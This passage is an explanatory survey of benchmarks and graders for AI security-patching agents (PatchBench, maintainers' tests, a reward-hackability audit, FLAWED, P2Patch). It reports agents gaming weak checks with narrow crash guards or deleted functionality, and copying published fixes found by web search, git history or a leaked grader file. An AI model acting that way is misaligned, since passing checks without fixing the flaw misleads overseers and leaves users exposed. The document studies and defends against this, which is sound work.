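The other doubt was about where the agents made their changes. Of Codex's patches, 81% changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls in the sanitizer's report. That alone is not suspicious, since about 60% of fixes did the same in a study that Wang and colleagues cite. But in 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix lies outside the crash stack, and 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed a function on the stack and stopped the crash.

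### A check in the wrong half of mruby

A flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows how such a patch can go wrong. mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. For each function call, the compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately but packs 15 or more into an array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide which form to expect, so it has to apply the same rule as the compiler.

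The compiler broke the rule for one kind of assignment, in which a keyword argument and the value to be assigned follow the ordinary arguments. With these two extras, the compiler has to pack the arguments once there are 13 ordinary ones, but its condition used 14, so it left them unpacked when there were exactly 13. The virtual machine then counted 15 arguments and treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. This caused an out-of-bounds read, the same type of flaw as in `get_value`. The public database entry, OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), rates its severity at 8.4 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might be able to run arbitrary code.

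mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. Their commit message on GitHub gives the reason: "we have extra 2 arguments coming". The agent in Shen and colleagues' example left the compiler alone. It added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value really is an array.

This check stops the reported crash but leaves the compiler's error in place. The agent protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. If the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program computes a wrong answer without crashing.

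A grader that replays only the original crashing input accepts the agent's patch. Another crashing input that reached an unprotected routine would expose the remaining memory error. The program's wrong answer is harder to detect because it doesn't trigger the sanitizer. Comparing the patched program with the original would not reveal it either, because both give the same wrong answer. The grader has to compare the patched program with a copy of mruby that has a repaired compiler.

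### How PatchBench makes its tasks

Shen and colleagues took their flaws from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws in C and C++ projects, and prepared them in five steps:

1. They selected flaws whose fix lies away from the crash. For each flaw, they recorded the chain of function calls when the program first reached the code that the developers had changed, and compared it with the crash stack. They kept a flaw only if the changed functions were absent from the crash stack and the two chains had no more than half their functions in common. For example, two chains of six functions that share four have eight different functions between them, an overlap of 4/8, which just qualifies.
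2. They transplanted each flaw into a newer version of its project. Reversing the developers' fix gave them a change that reintroduces the flaw, and they searched for the newest version in which this change still worked.
3. They altered the code around the fix so that the old patch would no longer apply. They renamed variables, rewrote loops, reordered code and made other changes meant to preserve its behaviour, then repaired by hand whatever broke.
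4. They audited each fix by hand to produce a reference patch. They discarded tasks where the developers' patch missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the rest. ARVO lists one patch for the graphics library Skia that only changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input. The known proof stopped working, but the flaw remained.
5. They kept only tasks with a working fuzzer and a usable suite of unit tests, which are tests of individual parts of the program.

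The 213 tasks come from 32 projects. For the three agents in the memorization study, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. It is unclear how much of the earlier similarity came from memory, because the new tasks also make the right place to patch harder to find. About 40% of the patches had a similarity of zero, meaning they changed entirely different code from the reference patch.

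### Comparing a patch with a repaired program

To produce test inputs, Shen and colleagues run two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One starts from the original proof, follows the same path through the program and then branches off, finding a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other, the project's standard fuzzer, explores more widely and finds a median of four.

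They then run every input on both the vulnerable program and the reference-patched program. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program form the crashing set, which includes the original proof. Inputs that crash neither program form the benign set.

For the security check, the agent's patched program must run the whole crashing set without a sanitizer error. It may either reject these inputs or process them. The semantic check, which tests whether the program still does its job, has three parts:

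- No benign input may cause a sanitizer error.
- The program's output on every benign input must match that of the reference-patched program.
- The program must pass every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

Shen and colleagues modified each harness to record the program's output, such as decoded values or the contents of a file. They also ran the reference-patched program three times and discarded inputs whose output varied between runs.

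A training environment would have to keep this recording code out of the model's reach. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate patches, describes an older test setup for PHP in which the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own test results.

### Results for 11 agents

Shen and colleagues tested eight combinations of a general-purpose agent and a model, along with the systems of the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge: Atlantis from Team Atlanta, Buttercup from Trail of Bits and RoboDuck from Theori, all three updated to use 2026 models. Every agent was prompted to fix the root cause and could compile the program and replay the proof. The last column of the table shows the number of patches that pass every check divided by the number that stop the original proof.

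| Agent | Stops the original proof | Passes the security check | Passes every check | Share of proof-stopping patches that pass every check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 52% |
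| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 57% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 59% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 55% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 64% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 55% |

Testing patches only by replaying the original proof of concept inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. The top three agents score over 97% on that test, but between 75% and 82% on the security check and somewhat more than half once the semantic check is added. Relying on the proof of concept alone also distorts the ranking, since OpenHands with GPT-5 drops from fourth to eighth when every check counts.

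The inflation is probably smaller for an ordinary mix of flaws. PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix lies outside the crash stack, and these are the flaws for which a patch at the point of the crash is most likely to be wrong.

The contest systems did worse than general-purpose agents using the same or similar models. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this gap to designs that compensated for the weak planning of earlier models. For example, one component of Atlantis restricts each patch to a single function.

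Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gains beyond $15. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

### What a single-proof reward would reinforce

Codex's results can be used in the false-accept formula to estimate what training on each grader would reward. The percentages correspond to 207 patches that stopped the original proof, 126 of which passed every check. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches by hand and found that 7.1% of those that passed, or nine, still left the cause partly unfixed. That leaves 117 correct patches and 96 failures. If the checks rejected no correct patches, the base rate p is 117/213, or 55%. A single proof accepts 90 of the 96 failures, so a is 94% and b is 0:

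share of rewarded attempts that are correct = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.94) = 57%

The next table repeats the calculation as the grader adds checks.

| Grader | Patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | False-accept rate (a) | Rewarded patches that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original proof only | 207 | 90 | 94% | 57% |
| Adds related crashing inputs | 174 | 57 | 59% | 67% |
| Adds unit tests and sanitizer checks on benign inputs | 144 | 27 | 28% | 81% |
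| Adds comparison of outputs | 126 | 9 | 9% | 93% |

Youden's index rises from 0.06 with a single proof, which barely separates correct attempts from wrong ones, to 0.91 with every check.

A model this strong would often get no learning signal from the single proof, because every attempt in a group would pass. If Codex stopped the proof at the same 97.2% rate on every task, all eight attempts would pass in about 80% of groups of eight, and in more if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. With the full set of checks, all eight attempts would probably fail on many of the 67 tasks that no agent solved, which would also leave no learning signal.

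Codex's wrong patches also follow patterns that a model could learn to repeat. Of its 81 patches that stopped the original proof but failed another check, 41 added a narrow guard near the crash, such as a bounds test or an early return. For example, in the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before the overflow, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists. Proportions were similar for Claude Code (47 of 87) and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). The agents made these changes even though they were prompted to address the root cause. A reward based only on the original proof would reinforce this habit, because nearly all such patches would score 1.

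Other patches avoided the crash by changing what the program does. Claude Code rewrote a loop in the 3D-model library Assimp, which changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Retrying against a weak check may make this behaviour more common. In announcing AutoPatchBench, an earlier patch benchmark, Meta (2025) reported that models more often removed or altered code just to avoid a crash when they had to retry within the same conversation. Reinforcement learning differs from retrying, but it puts similar pressure on a model to satisfy the check.

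### Using the comparison for training

Extending PatchBench's grader to thousands of tasks would take a lot of work because each task needs an audited reference patch. SEC-bench's developers automated most of their work, but they too inspected the tasks by hand. Without a reference patch, a grader can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, as Shen and colleagues suggest for patches in everyday use. But this comparison would penalize patches that correct wrong behaviour, as the mruby developers' fix does.

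The grader can fuzz each task once and reuse the inputs for every attempt, because the fuzzers run on the vulnerable program. At 20 minutes per task, fuzzing all 213 tasks takes 71 hours of machine time. With the 12 hours per flaw that Wang and colleagues allowed, it would take more than 2,500 hours. For each attempt, the grader still has to build the program, replay the inputs and run the unit tests. Model fees came to about $6,500 for all 11 agents, or $2.77 per attempt, so eight attempts at every task would cost around $4,700.

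The drawback of reusing inputs is that they were not generated to explore the code a particular patch adds. Shen and colleagues' checks missed some wrong patches, which they found had changed the program's surrounding state in ways the inputs did not exercise. AutoPatchBench instead fuzzes each patched program for ten minutes. This can reach new code, but with eight attempts at each of 213 tasks, every pass through the tasks would take 284 hours of fuzzing.

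Comparing outputs could also reject a valid fix that differs from the reference. PatchBench reduces this risk by comparing outputs only on benign inputs. In the `get_value` example, index 10 crashes the vulnerable program, so a patch may return −1 or any other error value and still pass. However, a patch can also pass if it refuses a legitimate input that used to crash, even if the reference-patched program handles that input properly. Some risk of rejecting valid fixes remains, because fuzzers produce many malformed inputs that happen not to crash, and two reasonable fixes might treat some of them differently.

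Shen and colleagues read all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only the output comparison and judged every one to be wrong. This is good evidence that few such rejections are mistaken, but with only 18 cases, the true share could be as high as about 15%. The researchers did not report a similar review of patches that failed the unit tests. Some of the 67 unsolved tasks may therefore have a check that is too strict.

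AutoPatchBench compares the programs in more detail. Its grader examines the arguments, variables and return values of functions during execution, so it is more likely to reject a valid patch that reaches the same result by different intermediate steps. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had already survived fuzzing and judged five correct. The comparison accepted all five, but that is too small a sample to rule out a high false-reject rate. It also accepted seven of the 39 wrong patches, a false-accept rate of 18%. Because correct patches were rare, those seven made up more than half of the 12 it accepted. Meta suggests using the benchmark's tooling as a reward for reinforcement learning.

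All three benchmarks cover only C and C++, and only flaws that a sanitizer or a crash can reveal. Lee and colleagues write that web applications, operating-system kernels and distributed systems need other methods of verification. For example, a web application that does not check a user's permissions returns private data without crashing. Comparing outputs with a repaired copy of the application could still work, but PatchBench sorts its inputs by whether they crash the vulnerable program, so it would put an attack on this flaw in the benign set. The benign set would expose an incorrect patch only if the fuzzer happened to generate a request for data that the user should not see.

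## Maintainers' tests, expert review and leaked answers

PatchBench compares each patch with a repaired program that somebody has audited by hand. Many projects already have tests for what a good fix should do, because developers often add them when they repair a flaw, and using these tests takes less work than an audit. They check that the program behaves as the developers intended, including on inputs close to the one that caused the crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used such tests to grade patches for 112 old security bugs. They also investigated how a test environment can leak answers or fail correct patches.

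### Four checks on 112 bugs

The three researchers, at Northwestern University, took the bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of the 112, 25 are in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Their grader has four phases:

1. It rebuilds the project with the model's patch.
2. It runs the proof of vulnerability ten times and requires that none of the runs crash, because some flaws trigger only occasionally.
3. It runs the project's existing regression tests.
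4. It adds the maintainers' tests and runs the suite again.

The researchers kept a bug only if the developers' own patch passed all four phases. They left out fixes without a meaningful new test, so the collection probably favours well-maintained projects.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows what the fourth phase adds. The `range()` function returns a list of the values between two end points, so `range(1, 4)` returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. To decide whether to treat the end points as text or numbers, the function added the internal codes for their types and compared the total with the total for two strings. Some mixed pairs had the same total, so the function treated a non-string value as a string. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the program.

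PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch leaves the sum alone, checks the types just before the crash, and raises an error unless both values are strings. Both patches build, stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. However, PHP allows a number to be combined with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and returns a list of numbers. The developers' patch still returns this list, while the defensive patch raises an error. The maintainers' test checks that this call returns the exact list expected, so only the fourth phase distinguishes the two patches.

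Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes regression tests | Passes maintainers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail maintainers' tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

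Counting every patch that stops the crash as a success inflates Opus 4.7's success rate by a factor of 1.49. The average factor is 1.83 on PatchBench, which contains only flaws that must be fixed somewhere other than where the crash occurs. The regression tests do little to correct this, since almost every patch passes them.

In Le and colleagues' data, the share of patches that pass the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points over the whole period from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the share that stop the crash rose by 12.5. They nevertheless write that models are improving much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than at stopping crashes.

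Of Opus 4.7's patches, 44 failed the maintainers' tests, but 33 of those still stopped the crash. If the maintainers' tests are right, a grader that only replays the proof has a false-accept rate of 75%, and a third of the patches it rewards are wrong.

### What the model is told

The crash-stopping rate also depends on the information in the prompt. Le and colleagues changed one item at a time, using Sonnet 4.0:

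| Information added to the prompt | Bugs | Stops the crash | Passes maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How to build and test the project | 25 in C/C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| How to build and test the project | 62 in Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| How to build and test the project | 25 in Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| The proof, as readable Go code | 62 in Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
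| The proof, as an input file | 25 in C/C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Build instructions raised the rate for C and C++ by 20 percentage points. Go and Rust projects mostly share standard build commands, but each C or C++ project has its own procedure, and an agent that cannot build a project cannot test its patch. The gain was five bugs out of 25, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so its size is uncertain.

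With a readable proof, the model stopped the crash in 16 more of the Go bugs, but only four more of its patches passed the maintainers' tests. The proof's Go code shows which function crashes and how the grader will call it, which helps a model pass that particular check. A training environment could show the model one proof and keep others back for grading.

### How the environment gave away answers

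All 112 bugs have published fixes, so an agent may be able to find the answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code did this:

- **Web search.** After reading about a flaw in a Go compression library, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the developers' fix. Its final message cited the page.
- **Project history.** The version-control system Git stores every past change to a project. The description of one bug mentioned that an older bug had returned, so the agent looked up the older fix, which contained the same change that the new one needed. It copied the change almost line for line. A human developer might well have done the same.
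- **A configuration file.** An early version of the test setup left the grader's files where the agent could read them. One of these files gave the location of the developers' patch, and the agent's edits came out identical to it.

A stricter grader cannot catch these cases because the copied patch is correct, so the environment has to keep the agent from getting the answer. Turning off the agent's search tool is not enough, since an agent with a command line can download a page directly. Le and colleagues recommend cutting off the network. Their standard setup replaces the project's history with a single entry containing the flawed version and keeps the grader's files out of the agent's workspace.

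Few existing environments take all these precautions. In a survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, Le and colleagues found none that enforced network isolation. Six, including SEC-bench and ARVO, kept the full project history. That history may also explain some of the near-copies of developers' patches that Shen and colleagues found on SEC-bench. Unless the researchers removed it first, some agents may have read the fix in the workspace instead of remembering it from training.

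### How the environment failed correct fixes

In one of the Go projects, the web framework Fiber, the agent wrote a correct fix and extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers' test changed the same file, and the grader could not merge the two versions. It recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' version.

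Another problem was a hidden feature of Claude Code that sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The researchers' setup had no connection to that model, so every check hung for about two minutes before the command ran. The delays affected large projects most, and tasks that needed many commands could run out of time, which looked like a lack of skill in the results.

The researchers estimate that each fault they describe, including the leaks, affected about 5% to 32% of the bugs in a full run. Colliding tests were the most common fault.

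### Why these errors matter more in training

An error of this kind shifts a leaderboard score by a few points and may change the order of closely matched models. When the error occurs in training, it affects what the model learns.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. It passes once, by looking up the published fix, and fails the seven times it tries to solve the task itself. Under GRPO, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training therefore makes the model more likely to look up published fixes. Looking up fixes doesn't help with a newly discovered flaw, and neither does recalling a memorized patch.

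Failing a correct fix can discourage good work in the same way. Suppose all eight attempts contain a correct fix, but four fail because they also add a test that conflicts with the maintainers' file. Those four get an advantage of −1 and the rest get +1, so the model learns to stop writing tests.

The score correction described earlier would not remove either effect, because these errors depend on what the model does instead of occurring at random.

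### An audit of code training environments

Maintainers' tests can also accept wrong patches. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of general software issues mentioned earlier, takes its tests from the developers' own fixes, so an audit of it shows how well such tests work as a reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026; first published in June, revised in November) audits both SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training.

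For each task, Rajan gave an attacking model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which is the developers' fix. The model proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these in the task's own environment and compared the text of each passing patch with the reference to discard copies. Rajan then ran the remaining passing patches and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had written. A task counted as accepting a wrong patch if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

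The results for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks depend heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue describes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the audit put the Sonnet 4 figure at 28.6% because it counted three tasks on which the attacker's only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. On R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid alternative, so the last column is the safer estimate. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two projects.

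To see how often ordinary attempts pass with a wrong patch, Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Only attempts that passed the tests went into the data, so the tests acted as the reward. In 19.4% of these attempts, the patch behaved differently from the reference on an input that the issue describes. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and adding a second model's review gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts.

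Some of the wrong fixes weakened security. One patch to a service that issues login tokens removed the checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. The reviewing model judged 5.4% of the attempts in the R2E-Gym training data to be wrong. One of these sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site, although the setting in use was meant to prevent this.

Most of the tests that Rajan's model wrote were faulty, which limits the obvious remedy of having a model write more tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some had simple programming errors, such as importing code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a training environment used such a test without checking it, the grader would reject the developers' own fix and probably most other correct patches. Youden's index would fall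 to zero or below, and the model being trained would learn nothing useful from the task.

Running each new test on the reference patch removes these faults and takes little compute. A useful test must also fail on the wrong patch it is meant to block. Rajan asked a model to judge which of the remaining tests would do this, and it was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that running the test could settle. When Rajan instead ran the tests on both patches, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data.

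### FLAWED and a stricter definition of success

A reviewer can consider aspects of a patch that no existing test covers. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026), for example, counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. The study came from the new security laboratory of 1Password, a password-manager company.

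They chose six serious vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, and the AI tools Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each official fix changed several files, functions or routes through the code.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5. They combined three working modes, from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts per vulnerability, some of which contained wrong information. With 20 attempts at each combination, this came to 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts, about 6%, in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

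| Outcome | Share |
|---|---:|
| Fixes the flaw without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but changes unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw, adds a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Over a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run commands. Both models often altered certain characters in the input, but different input might still get past that fix. The better fix was to replace the component with a restricted version.

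According to 1Password, the success rate was 31% when the prompt gave correct guidance about the flaw and its fix, and 15% when the guidance was wrong. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique written before 1Password revised its account in October, quotes a similar figure from the paper for wrong guidance, 15.2%, but a much higher one for correct guidance, 65.0%. The overall 26% therefore depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. The rate also varied widely between the six vulnerabilities.

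### Problems with the grading

Models, rather than experts, graded most of these patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

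The graders also judged patches against the official ones, but the first official fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's developers corrected in the next change. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the 783 patches for this flaw repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24. They also accepted many Chrome patches that only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

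flyingpenguin presents these errors as proof that the headline figures are false. But both errors made patches look better than they were, so they cannot explain why the success rate was so low. Other grading mistakes may have gone the other way.

Security researchers also objected to the FLAWED paper. Hussain's *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) criticizes the paper for claiming that little earlier work existed while omitting AutoPatchBench and other relevant studies. Trail of Bits argues that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. The company has an interest in the dispute because it works with OpenAI on a project to find and fix bugs in open-source software (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the FLAWED paper criticizes two patches from that project.

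Six difficult vulnerabilities, chosen by one company's laboratory, cannot give a general success rate for AI patching. Thousands of attempts make the estimate for each vulnerability more precise but provide little evidence about other flaws. 1Password also acknowledges that its limits on cost and tools may have reduced the models' performance.

### Tests or experts as a source of reward

Maintainers' tests are much faster to use in training than expert review. Le and colleagues chose projects that take less than half an hour to build and test. Eight attempts at each of their 112 bugs would produce 896 patches, and building and testing each one once would take at most 448 hours of machine time, which a developer can spread over many computers. The reviewers of DARPA's competition needed a person-week to read the patches that had passed their automatic checks. At Opus 4.7's rate, about 800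 of the 896 patches would stop the crash. Reading those would take more than seven person-weeks, even if the reviewers' one week had covered all 110 patches from both of their agents. A training run may also repeat the same tasks many times, which would produce more patches to review.

However, maintainers' tests exist only for flaws that developers have already fixed and written a suitable test for. Those fixes are usually public, which makes leaks and memorization more likely. Experts can assess a patch even when the flaw is new and has no official fix.

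Tests are more likely to reject a valid fix that differs from the developers' version. In the `get_value` example, a maintainers' test might require −1 for a bad index and fail a patch that reports the error in another way. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests may be too narrow, so some of the 33 patches from Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash but failed these tests may be valid. In an audit that Rajan cites, OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. In *CVE-Bench*, a patch benchmark covering 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, the official fixes passed all the security tests, but five of the tests rejected valid alternatives. Correcting those tests in May 2026 raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

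An expert can recognize an unfamiliar fix as valid, but a strict definition of success can still exclude patches that a project would accept. In FLAWED, a patch that closed the flaw but rejected some valid inputs did not count as a success, though a project's developers might accept such a patch as a temporary fix for an urgent flaw. An expert who relies on the official patch may also miss its mistakes, as the graders did with the Linux flaw.

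Experts could instead check the tests, so they would need to review each task only once, however many attempts the model makes. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to verify patches by running them and to keep experts as the final reviewers. Rajan's method could supply more tests for the experts to check, but each test is only certain to block the wrong patch it was written for. As training changes the model, developers would have to keep looking for new wrong patches that pass.

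## P2Patch and the use of an attacker to grade a patch

Tests written in advance cover only the wrong patches that somebody foresaw. Another approach is to let an attacker study each finished patch, and to give credit only if the attacker fails to bypass it. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) built a repair system on this idea in *P2PATCH*. They did not use it to train a model, but its checks could serve as a grader, and their results give some indication of how well they would work.

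The main example is plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write a file outside the destination folder. In 2016 the library's developers added a check that a file's full path begins with the same characters as the destination folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way, such as `target_old` next to `target`. The developers closed the gap in 2025 by comparing whole folder names.

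### How P2Patch works

P2Patch uses two agents, an exploiter and a patcher, both of which run on the same language model. An ordinary program called the orchestrator runs whatever they produce and decides whether it worked. The process has five stages:

1. The system receives a finding, which gives the type of weakness, the relevant places in the code and often the suspected route from an outsider's input to the dangerous operation. The finding leaves out the flaw's public identifier and the official fix.
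2. The exploiter turns the finding into a live proof of vulnerability, which has to work on the flawed program. If three attempts fail, the run ends without a patch.
3. The patcher changes the program until the proof stops working. It can correct its patch twice.
4. The exploiter examines the patched program and searches for a bypass, a different input that exploits the same flaw.
5. If the bypass works, the patcher corrects the patch so that it stops both the bypass and the original proof. The exploiter then attacks again, for up to four rounds.

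At the end, the orchestrator replays every bypass from the run and checks for regressions. Two reviewers then read the patch without knowing which model or configuration produced it.

Some teams in DARPA's contest also looked for inputs that still crashed a patched program, but they ran a fuzzer for at most five minutes. An agent can read the patch and work out what it fails to cover. It can also find flaws that never cause a crash, such as the one in plexus-utils.

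The orchestrator classifies each run of a proof as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build is inconclusive and earns neither agent any credit. If a failed build counted as blocked, the patcher could succeed by breaking the build. The orchestrator also undoes any change the exploiter makes to the program or the patcher makes to the proofs.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM guard against broken builds more simply in *The History Is the Detector* (2026). Their exploit must fail on the patched program and work again once they remove the patch. This confirms that the patch stopped that exploit, but their system does not search for other exploits.

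An environment built on this method would usually have to produce its own working proofs of concept. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 4.1% of 75,807 publicly catalogued flaws had a public proof of concept within a year of disclosure.

### Measuring patches with unseen attacks

A patch that has been corrected against a set of bypasses will naturally block them, so Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches on separate proofs. They wrote these by hand, completed them before scoring, and never showed them to the agents. The resulting benchmark covers 101 flaws, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. It has two kinds of proof:

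- A fix-closed proof works on the flawed program but not on the officially patched one. There are 324 of these, and every flaw has at least one.
- A residual proof works on both versions, which means that the official patch left a gap. There are 66 of these, for 40 of the flaws.

The researchers calculate coverage separately for each kind:

coverage = proofs blocked / (proofs blocked + proofs that still work)

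Fix-closed coverage measures how much of the official patch's protection a new patch provides. Residual coverage measures the protection it adds beyond the official patch, which a grader based on that patch cannot reward. Both measures exclude inconclusive runs, are averaged over the flaws, and count a flaw as zero if the system produced no accepted patch.

The suites are independent of the repair process, but the same researchers designed both, and the suites contain only the attacks those researchers thought of. Later fixes support some of the residual proofs. Developers closed 14 of the gaps that these proofs exploit, with a median delay of just over two years after the official fix.

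### What the attacker added

In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter found a working bypass after the patch had stopped the original proof. It found 68 bypasses in total. The orchestrator confirmed that each one worked but did not automatically check that it used a different route.

The researchers compared the full system with a single pass, in which the same patching agent received the finding but no proof and faced no attacker. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The full system raised fix-closed coverage from 78.1% to 84.7% and residual coverage from 42.1% to 62.5%. Both gains were statistically significant, although the two versions tied on fix-closed coverage for 81 of the 101 flaws. The mean cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

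A third configuration, with a live proof but no bypass search, separates the two sources of improvement:

| Configuration | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a live proof | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With a live proof and bypass search | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gain from the live proof alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Bypass search improved fix-closed coverage for ten flaws and residual coverage for seven, and it did not lower either measure for any flaw. Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds, and the fourth added no measurable benefit.

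### Comparison with other repair systems

Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran three published systems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored their patches on the same proofs. SAN2PATCH works from a sanitizer's report, PatchAgent revises its patches after failed tests, and LoopRepair refines its own using traces of how data moves through the program. Each comparison covers only the flaws that both systems could attempt, with the number of flaws in brackets.

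| System | Fix-closed coverage, system → P2Patch | Residual coverage, system → P2Patch | System's mean cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAN2PATCH | 60.8% → 92.2% (33) | 10.0% → 60.0% (10) | $0.48 |
| LoopRepair | 32.5% → 93.0% (39) | 18.2% → 63.6% (11) | $0.38 |
| PatchAgent | 83.6% → 92.9% (16) | 16.7% → 66.7% (6) | at least $0.32 |

P2Patch cost $2.09 per run, four to seven times as much. The researchers warn that the comparisons are "not a global ranking", because the systems had different inputs and tried to patch different flaws. The gaps between systems therefore do not measure the value of bypass search, which the comparison between configurations isolates better.

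LoopRepair tested each patch on a single crashing input and reported patches for 30 of 40 flaws, but only ten of those patches blocked every fix-closed proof. When Tran and colleagues ran LoopRepair with two other models, it stopped the benchmark's own proof for only about half of 35 flaws, even though it had access to that proof.

### How much surviving an attack proves

A failed attack may mean that the patch is correct or that the attacker wasn't good enough. Let q be the chance that the attacker finds a bypass when the patch is wrong. The false-accept rate is then 1 − q. If every confirmed bypass is genuine, there are no false rejects, and the earlier formula for a base rate of p becomes

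share of surviving patches that are correct = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

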